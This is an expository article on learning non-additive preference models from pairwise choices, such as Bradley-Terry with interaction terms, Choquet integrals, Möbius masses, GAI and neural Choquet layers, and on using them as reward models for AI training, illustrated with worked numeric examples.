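# Learning non-additive models of human preferences from choices and using them as AI objectives

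## Choices, attributes and the assumption of additivity

A preference model describes mathematically what a person or group tends to choose. Its core is usually a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options that people prefer. Researchers estimate these functions from observed choices to predict behaviour, advise on decisions or study judgement. AI developers also use the fitted functions as objectives, training systems to produce outputs that score highly on them.

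Most preference models describe an option by its measured attributes, such as correctness, length or years of life gained, and add up what each attribute contributes. The sum is accurate only if the contribution of one attribute does not depend on the level of another, which is not always true. For example, more detail improves a correct answer but worsens a wrong one, because it gives the reader more false claims to believe. Such a dependence is called an interaction, and a utility function that contains one is non-additive.

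### From choices to an objective

Consider a person who puts questions to an AI system. Each reply is correct or wrong, and detailed or short. Suppose that the person's utilities are as follows (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| | Detailed | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

A developer cannot see this table, and the person could hardly write it down, but the developer can collect choices between replies. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) trace this method to models of discrete choice in their mathematical tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Researchers first applied these models to judgements about perceptual stimuli and to choices between means of urban transport. For language models, a person reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to answer a professor's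 email about a late assignment. The preferred reply drafts a polite apology, and the rejected one advises the student to "just say you were busy".

If people always took the option with the higher utility, their choices would reveal an order and nothing about distances. In practice the same person, faced twice with the same pair, may choose differently. Random utility models account for this with noise: at the moment of choice the person perceives the utility of each option plus a random error, and takes the option with the larger total. When the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

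P(A chosen over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here u is the utility function and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the utilities are equal. With the numbers in the table, the person chooses the correct and detailed reply over the correct and short one 73% of the time (a utility difference of 1), and over the wrong and detailed one 95% of the time (a utility difference of 3).

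The link function turns a utility difference into a choice probability, though in statistics the name usually refers to the inverse of this function. The logistic function is one option among several. Normally distributed errors give the probit link, under which a utility difference of 1 means a choice probability of 84% if the noise in the difference has unit variance. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, prove that a logistic link follows from psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which holds that adding an option to a menu never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two existing options. They add that the result is only as interesting as the model is believable. The link is therefore an assumption, and it also affects how large an interaction appears to be.

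Fitting runs the model backwards. The developer picks a family of functions and searches it for the member that makes the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average of

−log σ(u(winner) − u(loser))

over all comparisons. A comparison in which the fitted function puts the winner ahead by 1 adds 0.31 to the total, and one in which it puts the winner behind by 1 adds 1.31. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. For this reason, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the data do not single out one function until the developer fixes the value of some reference option. The table above puts the wrong and detailed reply at 0.

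The fitted function then becomes a reward model: a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs, and that developers use to train the system or to select among its outputs. In the standard recipe the developer adjusts the language model to maximize

average reward − β × (divergence from a reference model)

where the reference model is the language model before this stage of training, the divergence is a measure of how far the new distribution of replies departs from the old one, and β sets the price of departing. The best attainable policy multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that the reference model produces the four kinds of reply equally often and that the reward model has recovered the table exactly. With β = 1, the trained model gives correct and detailed replies 64% of the time, correct and short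 ones 24%, wrong and short ones 9%, and wrong and detailed ones 3%. With β = 0.5 the share of correct and detailed replies rises to 86%.

The choice of a family of functions comes early in this chain and constrains every later step. If no function in the family contains an interaction between attributes, more data will not produce one, and the trained system will pursue an objective without it.

### Linear, additive and non-additive utility

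Discussions of preference models often use "linear" and "additive" as if they were one word. The difference matters for deciding whether a set of choices contains an interaction at all. A linear utility is a weighted sum of the raw attribute values:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An additive utility also has one term per attribute, but each term may be any function of that attribute:

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

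Linear utility functions are a special case of additive ones. A utility function is non-additive when it cannot be written as a sum of functions of one attribute each, because at least one term depends on two or more attributes together and cannot be split into a separate part for each.

People sometimes describe reasoning that requires a nonlinear term. Cousins and colleagues discuss interviews about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Some participants considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. A linear utility cannot represent that rule, since going from one dependent to two must add exactly as much utility as going from none to one. An additive utility can, with a function for dependents that jumps between 0 and 1 and stays flat from there. It can also represent diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less than the one before, because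 both patterns involve only one attribute.

A preference for balance is harder to classify. *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2023) describes a decision maker who scores options on two scales from 0 to 1 and prefers the balanced option (0.5, 0.5) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). No weighted mean gives this ranking. With weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to one, the unbalanced options score w₁ and w₂, and the balanced option scores their average, 0.5, which cannot exceed both. The paper's remedy is to add a bonus for doing well on both scales at once, such as the product of the two scores or the smaller of them. This bonus is positive at (0.5, 0.5) and zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

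The bonus is an interaction, but an additive function can produce the same ranking. The function √x₁ + √x₂ gives (0.5, 0.5) a score of about 1.41 and each lopsided option a score of 1, because returns diminish on each scale. The two functions differ in whether the value of improving one attribute depends on the other. Under the square roots, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.5 adds about 0.71 whatever the value of x₂. Under 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + min(x₁, x₂), it adds 0.25 when x₂ is 0 and 0.75 when x₂ is 0.5.

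Herin and colleagues' argument holds because they assume that an earlier procedure has already converted the raw attributes into utilities. The utilities then already account for any curvature, so a preference for balance among them does call for an interaction. A developer who starts from raw measurements, such as word counts or years, cannot assume this. Comparing a linear model with an interacting one can then mislead, since the interacting model may fit better only because its extra term approximates a curve that the linear model lacks. It is fairer to compare the interacting model with an additive model that has curved terms.

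### Why no sum fits the correct and detailed reply

An additive function with curved terms can represent the taste for balance, but no additive function can represent the ranking of the four replies. Suppose that some function f(correctness) + g(detail) did reproduce the order in the table. The correct and detailed reply ranks above the correct and short one, and f is the same for both, so g(detailed) must be greater than g(short). But the wrong and short reply ranks above the wrong and detailed one, so g(short) must also be greater than g(detailed), which is a contradiction.

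The size of the departure from additivity is a difference of differences. Detail adds 3 − 2 = 1 to a correct reply and 0 − 1 = −1 to a wrong one, and the interaction is the gap between these two effects:

3 − 2 − 0 + 1 = 2

For any additive function, the same calculation gives zero. If c stands for correctness and d for detail, each taking the value 0 or 1, the table can be written as u = 1 + c − d + 2cd, where the interaction is the coefficient of cd. Detail raises the utility of a correct reply and lowers that of a wrong one, so the order of the four replies is enough to rule out an additive function. If detail had helped both kinds of reply, but correct ones more, an additive function might have matched the order, and only the strength of the preferences could have revealed the interaction.

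Additivity can also be stated directly in terms of choice probabilities. Cousins and colleagues propose an axiom, noninteractive compositionality, under which the probability that people choose an option with two changed attributes over the original can be computed from the probabilities that they choose each singly changed version over the original. Together with three milder axioms, including that the order of presentation has no effect, this axiom yields an additive utility inside a link function. Also assuming linearity yields ordinary logistic or probit regression. Relaxing the axiom lets the function for one attribute vary with the levels of others.

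Preferences among the four replies violate the axiom. If the wrong, short reply is the original, a version changed only to be correct wins 73% of comparisons against it, a utility difference of +1. A version changed only to be detailed wins 27%, a difference of −1. An additive model adds these to get 0, so it must predict that a reply with both changes wins half the time. In the table, that reply's utility is 2 higher than the original's, so it wins 88% of the time, and the additive model's shortfall of 2 is again the interaction.

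Suppose a developer fits an additive model anyway, using a great many comparisons divided equally among the six possible pairs of replies. The best additive Bradley-Terry model then gives correctness a weight of about 1.8 and detail a weight of zero, because the effects of detail on correct and wrong replies cancel. This person's choices do depend on detail, although the fitted weights suggest otherwise. When a detailed and a short reply are both correct, the person chooses one of them 73% of the time, and when both are wrong, the person chooses the other kind 73% of the time.

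### Independence conditions

The question of when preferences over several attributes can be represented by a sum is older than the use of such sums in AI. Economists and decision analysts answered it in multi-attribute utility theory, the study of preferences over options that differ in several respects. *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (Debreu, 1959) is an early treatment. Utility is cardinal when the differences between its values are meaningful, as well as their order. Debreu studied three situations that give rise to cardinal utility, one of which involves choices made up of independent factors.

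The condition that matters for choices without risk is now called preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences among options that differ only within the group stay the same wherever the remaining attributes are fixed. For example, someone choosing a flat might trade rent against floor space at the same rate whether the commute is short or long. If every group of attributes meets this condition, at least three attributes matter, and the preferences are continuous, then an additive utility represents them. With only two attributes, the condition is too weak to guarantee an additive utility. The continuity assumptions are also open to question. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* describes the structural conditions of the classical theorems as unnecessarily strong, and the exact conditions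 as hardly testable. The four replies violate preferential independence itself, since the preference between detailed and short replies reverses depending on whether they are correct.

Gambles offer a sharper test of additivity. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, "often implicitly", and defined it using hypothetical gambles. Under what is now called additive independence, a person's preference between two gambles depends only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, not on which levels occur together. Suppose one coin toss gives either a correct, detailed reply or a wrong, short one, and another gives either a correct, short reply or a wrong, detailed one. In both, the reply is correct half the time and detailed half the time, so additive independence requires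 indifference. If the numbers in the table also govern choices under risk, the first gamble has an expected utility of 2 and the second an expected utility of 1, so people with these utilities would violate additive independence by preferring the gamble in which detail comes with correctness.

Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced utility independence, a weaker condition than additivity. It requires only that preferences among gambles over one attribute do not change with the fixed levels of the others. It permits some utility functions with product terms, which let attributes interact, and the additive function is a special case. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, gathered this theory into a book for practitioners.

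In that tradition, analysts checked an independence condition with the person concerned before choosing a formula. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes assessing the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that was not in stock and the percentage that passed its legal lifetime unused. He verified utility independence with her before using the theorem that limits the utility function to an additive or a multiplicative form. The same survey reports a study by Yntema and Klem of twenty US Air Force pilots, who judged how safe it was to land under various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers built a utility function with interactions for each pilot, then asked the pilot to choose between the two situations in each of forty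 pairs and compared the choices with those the function implied. They found the agreement satisfactory. Yntema and Klem used choices to test functions built from direct questioning, whereas researchers in preference learning derive the function from choices and seldom ask anyone about independence.

### Why linear utilities became the default

Much of preference learning nevertheless starts from a linear utility. According to Cousins and colleagues, earlier work modeled moral decisions mostly with simple classes, such as linear models and decision trees, or with neural networks and other models whose workings people cannot inspect.

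One reason to assume additivity is that it keeps the number of parameters small. A linear utility over n attributes needs n weights. Herin and colleagues count 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more attributes that might interact, or slightly more than a thousand for ten attributes and more than a million for twenty. Few people will answer enough comparisons to estimate all of those interactions. Allowing only interactions between pairs reduces the count for ten attributes to 45. Keeney also notes that his multiplicative form, which includes interactions, requires exactly the same information as the additive one, namely a utility function and a scaling constant for each attribute. The linear model's small number of parameters is therefore an argument against estimating every possible interaction separately, but a much weaker argument against including any interactions.

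A better argument for additive models is that they are easy to read. In a linear Bradley-Terry model, each weight is the change in the log-odds of being chosen (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing) for one more unit of the attribute. A doctor or a regulator can look at the list of weights and object to one. If detail interacts with another attribute, no single number describes its value, because that value depends on the kind of reply.

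Linear models are also easy to fit. The loss given earlier is a convex function of the weights, so it has no false minima where a search could get stuck. Some non-additive models share this advantage. If a developer adds the product of correctness and detail to the data as another column, the loss stays convex because the utility is still a weighted sum of known quantities. The same holds for square roots, thresholds and any other transformation fixed in advance. The loss stops being convex when the model has to learn the transformations together with the weights, as a neural network does.

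## Utility functions with interacting attributes

Adding the product of correctness and detail to a linear model gives it one interaction and keeps it easy to fit. With more attributes, the developer must also decide which groups of attributes may interact and what shape the added terms take. Decision theorists have developed several families of utility functions that handle these choices differently. Many of them require raw measurements to be converted first into attribute scores between 0 (worst) and 1 (best).

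### Capacities and Möbius masses

A linear model has one weight per attribute, while a capacity has one for every group of attributes. The weight of a group S, written v(S), is the value of an option that scores 1 on each attribute in S and 0 on all the others. The empty group has weight 0 and the full group has weight 1. In the standard definition, a capacity is also monotone, meaning that adding an attribute to a group never lowers the group's weight. A group's weight need not equal the sum of its members' weights. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) calls the interaction between two attributes positive when the pair's weight is more than the sum of their separate weights, and negative when it is less.

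The Möbius mass m(S) is the part of a group's weight that its smaller subgroups do not account for. For a single attribute it is simply the weight. For a pair it is

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j})

which is the same difference of differences that measured the interaction between correctness and detail. For larger groups the subtraction continues with alternating signs:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all groups T inside S

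where |S| is the number of attributes in S. Adding up the masses of all the groups inside S gives v(S) again, so the masses contain the same information as the capacity. Each of the 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible interactions has its own mass, which makes 1,013 for ten attributes and 1,048,555 for twenty.

Herin and colleagues give an example with three attributes:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
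|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight v | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mass m | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each pair's weight equals the sum of its members' weights, so the pairs have no mass. All three attributes together have a weight of 1.0, although their separate weights sum to 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is a bonus for doing well on all three.

### The multilinear utility and the Choquet integral

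A capacity settles the value of options whose scores are all 0 or 1. For scores in between, the developer needs a rule for how much of each mass an option earns. Herin and colleagues write the common rules in one form:

F(x) = Σ m(S) × φ_S(x), summed over all groups S

where φ_S turns the scores of the attributes in S into a single number. In the multilinear utility, φ_S is the product of the scores. In the discrete Choquet integral, which takes its name from the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, it is the smallest of them. For a single attribute both rules return the score itself, so without interactions both functions are the same weighted mean.

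With the masses in the table, the option x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) gets these values:

Multilinear: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.36 + 0.036 = 0.396

Choquet: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44

The separate attributes contribute 0.36 in both cases, so the gap comes from the bonus. Under the minimum, the option gets a fifth of the bonus because its weakest score is 0.2. Under the product, it gets only 9% because every score below 1 reduces the bonus further.

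Each function also has a formula in terms of the capacity itself. The multilinear utility is

ML(x) = Σ v(S) × (product of xᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − xᵢ for i not in S)

This is the expected weight of a random group that contains each attribute independently with a probability equal to its score. The Choquet integral instead adds up the value in layers, from the lowest score to the highest. In the example, all three attributes score at least 0.2, which adds 0.2 × v({1, 2, 3}) = 0.2. Attributes 1 and 3 both score at least 0.5, which is 0.3 higher and adds 0.3 × v({1, 3}) = 0.12. Only attribute 3 reaches 0.9, which is another 0.4 higher and adds 0.4 × v({3}) = 0.12. The total is again 0.44.

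The two functions also differ in how much an improvement adds to the value. With the Choquet integral, raising the weakest score from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.06, twice the 0.03 added by raising the strongest from 0.9 to 1. With the multilinear utility, the same two changes add nearly equal amounts, 0.038 and 0.034.

The Choquet integral can also be read as a weighted mean whose weights depend on the order of the scores. When attribute 2 has the lowest score, it receives the whole bonus and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 when attribute 1 has the lowest score, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 when attribute 3 does. At x these three means are 0.44, 0.56 and 0.72, and the Choquet value is the lowest of them. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2016) explains that the integral is always the minimum of a set of weighted means if the capacity is convex, which means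 that an attribute adds at least as much weight to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. If the capacity gives every group a weight of 0 or 1, the integral returns one of the scores. With three attributes, it returns the minimum if only the full group has weight 1, the maximum if every non-empty group does, and the median if every group of at least two does.

The multilinear utility has a separate justification, based on choices between gambles. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013, originally from 1995) restates the classical result that if each attribute is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is a multilinear combination of one function per attribute. In the paper's example, a person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. Health is better than illness at either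 level of wealth, and wealth is better than poverty at either level of health, so utility independence holds. If h and w are 1 when the person has health and wealth respectively, and 0 otherwise, the function is 2h + w + 2hw. Because of the product term, this person prefers gambles in which health and wealth occur together, as in the earlier gambles over correct and detailed replies.

Taking a minimum makes sense only if scores on different attributes are comparable, so that 0.5 on correctness is as good as 0.5 on detail. Timonin objects that researchers usually learn only the capacity and assume this common scale, sometimes after simply rescaling the scores or assigning arbitrary numbers to categories. He considers the assumption rarely justified in practice. The multilinear family depends on it less, since stretching or shifting the scale of one attribute only changes the coefficients.

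If the attributes do share a scale, the minimum has an advantage over the product. Cardin, Couceiro and colleagues (2010) show in *Axiomatizations of signed discrete Choquet integrals* that the minimum is compatible with interval scales, such as temperature, where the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Changing them can reverse the product's ranking. For example, the product ranks (0.5, 0.5) above (0.2, 1), with values of 0.25 and 0.20. If the developer halves every score and adds 0.5, the options become (0.75, 0.75) and (0.6, 1), and the product ranks the second option higher, with values of 0.56 and 0.60. The minimum ranks the balanced option first both times.

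### A reversal that a Choquet integral can represent

*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) describes a school that ranks students by their marks in mathematics, physics and language, with an emphasis on science. If a student is weak in mathematics, the school gives more weight to physics as evidence of scientific ability. Otherwise, it gives more weight to language. Marks of (40, 90, 60) therefore rank above (40, 60, 90), but (80, 90, 60) rank below (80, 60, 90). No additive function can give both rankings, because the preference between physics and language depends on the mathematics mark.

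A Choquet integral can give both. Take weights of 0.4 for mathematics, 0.4 for physics, 0.3 for language, 0.5 for mathematics with physics, 0.9 for mathematics with language, 0.7 for physics with language, and 1 for all three (these numbers are invented for illustration). The values are then:

| Mathematics | Physics | Language | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 60 | 66 |
| 40 | 60 | 90 | 63 |
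| 80 | 90 | 60 | 74 |
| 80 | 60 | 90 | 81 |

The pair mathematics and physics has a mass of −0.3, since each partly substitutes for the other as a sign of scientific ability. The pair mathematics and language has a mass of 0.2. A higher mark never lowers a student's value, so the capacity is monotone even though the relative importance of two subjects reverses.

### Limiting the size of interactions

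A capacity is k-additive if no group of more than k attributes has any mass and some group of exactly k does. The capacity in the school example is 2-additive because it has no three-way mass. A 1-additive capacity gives a weighted mean. A 2-additive capacity allows interactions only within pairs and needs 55 masses for ten attributes or 210 for twenty. According to Herin and colleagues, k = 2 is the most common choice.

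The restriction rules out a bonus for doing well on every attribute, because that bonus is a mass on the full group. This matters more when there are more attributes. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) defines the best limited-degree polynomial approximation of a set function as the one with the smallest squared error over all combinations of zeros and ones. In the three-attribute example, the best approximation of the 0.4 bonus by single and pairwise terms is off by only 0.05 at every combination, so the option that scores 1 on every attribute still gets 0.35. With ten attributes, the same calculation gives that option only about 5% of the true bonus.

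Herin and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much k-additivity reduces predictive accuracy. They drew random capacities with few non-zero masses and no limit on group size, then generated 500 noisy comparisons from each. With eight attributes, a model that could use any group got 4% of new comparisons wrong, against 10% for a 2-additive model and 6% for a 3-additive one. With sixteen attributes, the errors were 6%, 22% and 49% respectively. The 3-additive model did little better than guessing, probably because it had to estimate 696 masses from 500 comparisons. The simulated preferences contained large interactions by design, so the results measure how much accuracy k-additivity loses when such interactions exist, but not how often they occur in people's preferences.

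The same function may also need few terms in one form and many in another. Herin and colleagues point out that the Choquet integral can be written with maxima instead of minima, and they give a three-attribute example that takes four terms with minima and seven with maxima. An equal mix of the best and worst scores (a case of the Hurwicz criterion, a rule for decisions under uncertainty) needs many terms in either version, but only two if the model may use both minima and maxima.

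### How to read interaction indices

Masses can mislead when groups overlap. In the three-attribute example, attributes 1 and 2 have no mass as a pair, yet they do interact in any option that scores well on attribute 3. An interaction index averages over such circumstances by giving each group a share of the masses of the larger groups that contain it:

Banzhaf index: I_B(S) = Σ m(T) / 2^(|T| − |S|)

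Shapley index: I_Sh(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

Both sums run over all groups T that contain S, including S itself. For attributes 1 and 2, both indices equal 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, the average of their interaction without attribute 3 (0) and with it (0.4). A positive index for a pair means that the attributes are complementary on average, and a negative index means that they are redundant. *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices* (2020) explains this for the Banzhaf index in the multilinear model.

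For a single attribute, the index measures overall importance. The Shapley values of the three attributes are about 0.23, 0.33 and 0.43, which sum to 1 because each attribute gets a third of the bonus. The Banzhaf values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9. The Banzhaf index of a group is also the coefficient of that group's product in the best approximation by a polynomial whose degree equals the group's size. Marichal and Mathonet (2009) extend the Banzhaf index to functions of scores anywhere between 0 and 1 in *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube*. The extended index measures the average rate at which the attributes change one another's effects, so a developer could compute it for a neural network as well as for a capacity.

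Two attributes can interact even when their index is zero. Suppose that attribute 1 had a mass of 0.3 and the pair of attributes 1 and 2 a mass of −0.2, with everything else as before. The pair would be redundant by 0.2 without attribute 3 and complementary by 0.2 with it, and both indices would be 0. The indices also need not sum to the weight of the full group, a property called efficiency. *Faith-Shap* (2022), a paper on alternative indices, points out that the Shapley interaction index loses this property once it covers groups of two or more. In the original example, the indices of single attributes and pairs sum to 1.6, while the full group weighs 1.

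### When the effect of an attribute changes sign

A monotone capacity never assigns a lower weight when an attribute is added, so it cannot represent the person who likes detail only in correct replies. If the wrong, short reply is the zero point, the utilities from the earlier table become v(correct) = 1, v(detailed) = −1 and v(correct and detailed) = 2. Adding detail to a wrong reply therefore lowers the weight from 0 to −1. Scoring brevity instead of detail violates monotonicity for correct replies. The wrong, detailed reply is then the zero point, and adding brevity to a correct reply lowers the weight from 3 to 2.

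Changing the aggregation rule does not help either, as long as it is monotone. Grabisch and Labreuche note that any function of the form F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)), with F strictly increasing in every argument, satisfies weak independence, meaning that whether one level of an attribute is better than another never depends on the other attributes. They assume this holds in most decision problems but mention that AI researchers also study preferences that violate it, such as a diner's preference between red and white wine that depends on the main course. Utility independence also excludes such preferences. Bacchus and Grove show that if detail were utility independent of correctness, utility would have the form f(correctness) + g(correctness) × h(detail), with g always positive. Correctness could then strengthen or weaken the effect of detail but never reverse it.

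Dropping the monotonicity requirement solves the problem. Cardin and colleagues study this signed Choquet integral and show that it is still a sum of minima weighted by Möbius masses, which may now take any sign. With c for correctness and d for detail, the utilities from the table are

u = 1 + c − d + 2 min(c, d)

The multilinear form with the same masses is u = 1 + c − d + 2cd. It agrees with the signed Choquet integral on all four kinds of reply, since the minimum and the product are equal when both scores are 0 or 1. The two functions differ on replies that are partly correct. If c = 0.6, the signed Choquet integral rises with detail until d reaches 0.6 and then falls, so the best reply is moderately detailed. The multilinear utility rises by 0.2 per unit of detail, so the best reply is as detailed as possible. Choices among the original four replies provide no evidence about which function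 is right.

For attributes that are either present or absent, signed masses are enough to represent any strict ranking of the options. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, use this fact but try to keep the number of masses small, since the unrestricted model has 2ⁿ − 1 for n attributes. In one of their examples, four attributes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the combination of the first three has a mass of −10. An option with exactly those three attributes has a value of −4, although each is desirable on its own. Five numbers describe these preferences, while a 3-additive model would use fourteen. When masses can have any sign, however, the developer can no longer guarantee that improving an option on one attribute, with the others unchanged, will not lower its utility.

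### Sums over overlapping groups

Generalized additive independence (GAI), which Fishburn proposed in 1967, drops the common scale as well as monotonicity. A GAI utility is a sum of functions of small groups of attributes:

U(x) = Σ u_S(x_S), summed over a chosen list of groups S

where x_S is the part of the option's description that concerns S. Each u_S can be any function of its attributes, and the groups may overlap. The correct/detailed table is itself a GAI term with four entries. If the person also cares about the tone of a reply, and the value of tone depends on correctness but not on detail, the utility is

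U = u₁(correctness, detail) + u₂(correctness, tone)

With ten levels per attribute, these two terms need 200 entries, while an unrestricted table would need 1,000. The choice of groups determines what the form excludes, which here is any direct interaction between detail and tone. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), GAI holds exactly when a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the combinations of levels within each group. This condition is additive independence if every group is a single attribute, and it excludes nothing if one group contains all the attributes.

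Bacchus and Grove connect this form to graphs. They call two sets of attributes conditionally additively independent if they don't interact once the other attributes are fixed, as with detail and tone for a given level of correctness. They show that every utility function has a graph whose points are the attributes, where one set of points separates two others exactly when those two are independent in this sense with the first set fixed. A developer can read the terms of the sum from the graph.

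The individual terms are hard to interpret, however, because any function of correctness can move from u₁ to u₂ without changing the total. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes how utility can "flow" between terms through shared attributes, so the values within one term have no meaning on their own. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example U = x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂), which never falls when a score rises. A standard procedure splits it into 2x₂ + x₁(x₃ + 1) − min(x₁, x₂), whose last term falls as its scores rise. Someone who looked at that term alone would conclude that improvements do harm. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that if the attributes have finitely many levels, the terms involve at most two attributes and weak independence holds, the utility can always be written as a sum of non-negative terms that never decrease as scores rise. The theorem does not cover the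 correct/detailed example, which violates weak independence.

### Kernels, Gaussian processes and neural networks

Other models do not require a list of interacting groups. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two options are, and a kernel model computes the utility of a new option from its similarity to the options in the data. Herin and colleagues use the kernel

K(x, x′) = (1 + x₁x₁′)(1 + x₂x₂′)…(1 + xₙxₙ′) − 1

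Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each non-empty group of attributes, so the kernel includes every product in the multilinear utility without listing them. For twenty attributes, twenty multiplications replace a sum of more than a million terms. The Choquet integral has a similar kernel that takes about n² steps to compute for n attributes. A kernel lets the developer include all the interactions, but the amount of data still limits how well the model can separate their effects.

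Gilbert and colleagues also cite work that learns preferences with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a kernel determines how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated. After the developer fits it to choices, it gives a best estimate and a range of plausible utilities for each option. The kernel still builds in assumptions about how attributes interact. For instance, a sum of kernels for single attributes yields only additive functions.

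Neural networks can approximate almost any smooth utility function, including one in which an attribute's effect changes sign. *ConjointNet* (2025) applies two network designs to conjoint analysis, a market research method for estimating how much people value each feature of a product, to avoid the conventional method's linear assumptions. The networks predicted preferences better than conventional conjoint analysis on two public datasets. This improvement alone does not show that attributes interacted, because it could also come from nonlinear effects of individual attributes, which a linear model cannot represent either.

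### Hierarchical and neural Choquet models

A hierarchical Choquet model combines attributes in stages. It might aggregate correctness and completeness into a content score, aggregate clarity and tone into a style score, and then aggregate the two scores. This can recover some of the expressiveness that k-additivity loses. For example, the minimum of four attributes is the minimum of two pairwise minima, so three 2-additive integrals can represent it, but a single one cannot. However, the chosen grouping limits which interactions the model can represent, because attributes in different branches can interact only through the branch scores. Bresson and colleagues (2020) designed neural networks whose parameters correspond exactly to those of hierarchical 2-additive Choquet integrals, with the hierarchy fixed in advance.

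Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, learn the grouping from data instead. Each unit in their network computes

C(u) = Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)]

where the second sum runs over pairs, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The minimum is high only if both inputs are high, so b measures complementarity. The maximum is high if either is, so c measures substitutability. Since max(uⱼ, uₗ) = uⱼ + uₗ − min(uⱼ, uₗ), the Möbius mass of a pair is b − c. The Shapley value of an input is its own weight plus half the weights of the pairs that contain it.

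CHOQOLATE is a concept-based image classifier, not a model of human preferences. Its inputs are scores from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, for how well an image matches concepts such as "muzzle" or "license plate". The researchers trained CHOQOLATE on class labels, not on choices between options. One layer condenses the concepts into a few units, eight in most experiments, and a second turns those into class scores. Accuracy was broadly on par with other concept-based methods on four datasets. With 200 bird species, it reached 34%, against 36% for the best competitor. The weights were readable enough to edit, and Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this on a bird dataset where the background is a misleading cue. When they set the weights of the background concepts to zero after training, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of images rose from 47% to 68%, though results varied widely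 between runs.

These results suggest that developers can train layers of Choquet integrals at a moderate scale and still inspect them. The results do not show whether such layers would fit human choices well, and two limitations that the researchers acknowledge would also apply to that use. The number of weights in each first-layer unit is the square of the number of inputs, or about 51,000 for the 226 bird concepts. The network is also monotone, so the presence of a concept can count in favour of a class but never directly against it. A reward model built the same way could not represent a preference for more detail in correct answers but less in wrong ones.

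## Fitting interaction terms to choices

A developer who suspects that two particular attributes interact can estimate the interaction with ordinary logistic regression. It is harder to find the few groups of attributes that interact among thousands or millions of candidates with only as many comparisons as people are willing to make.

### Logistic regression with product terms

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal u(A) − u(B). If u is a weighted sum of columns, each comparison supplies one row of differences between the two options, and logistic regression on these rows returns the weights. The regression needs no intercept, since an intercept would represent a preference for whichever option comes first. To include the interaction between correctness and detail, the developer multiplies the two attributes within each reply, then subtracts the second reply's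 product from the first's. Three comparisons from the running example determine all the weights:

| First reply | Second reply | Difference in correctness | Difference in detail | Difference in product | First reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, detailed | Correct, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Wrong, detailed | Wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Correct, short | Wrong, short | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |

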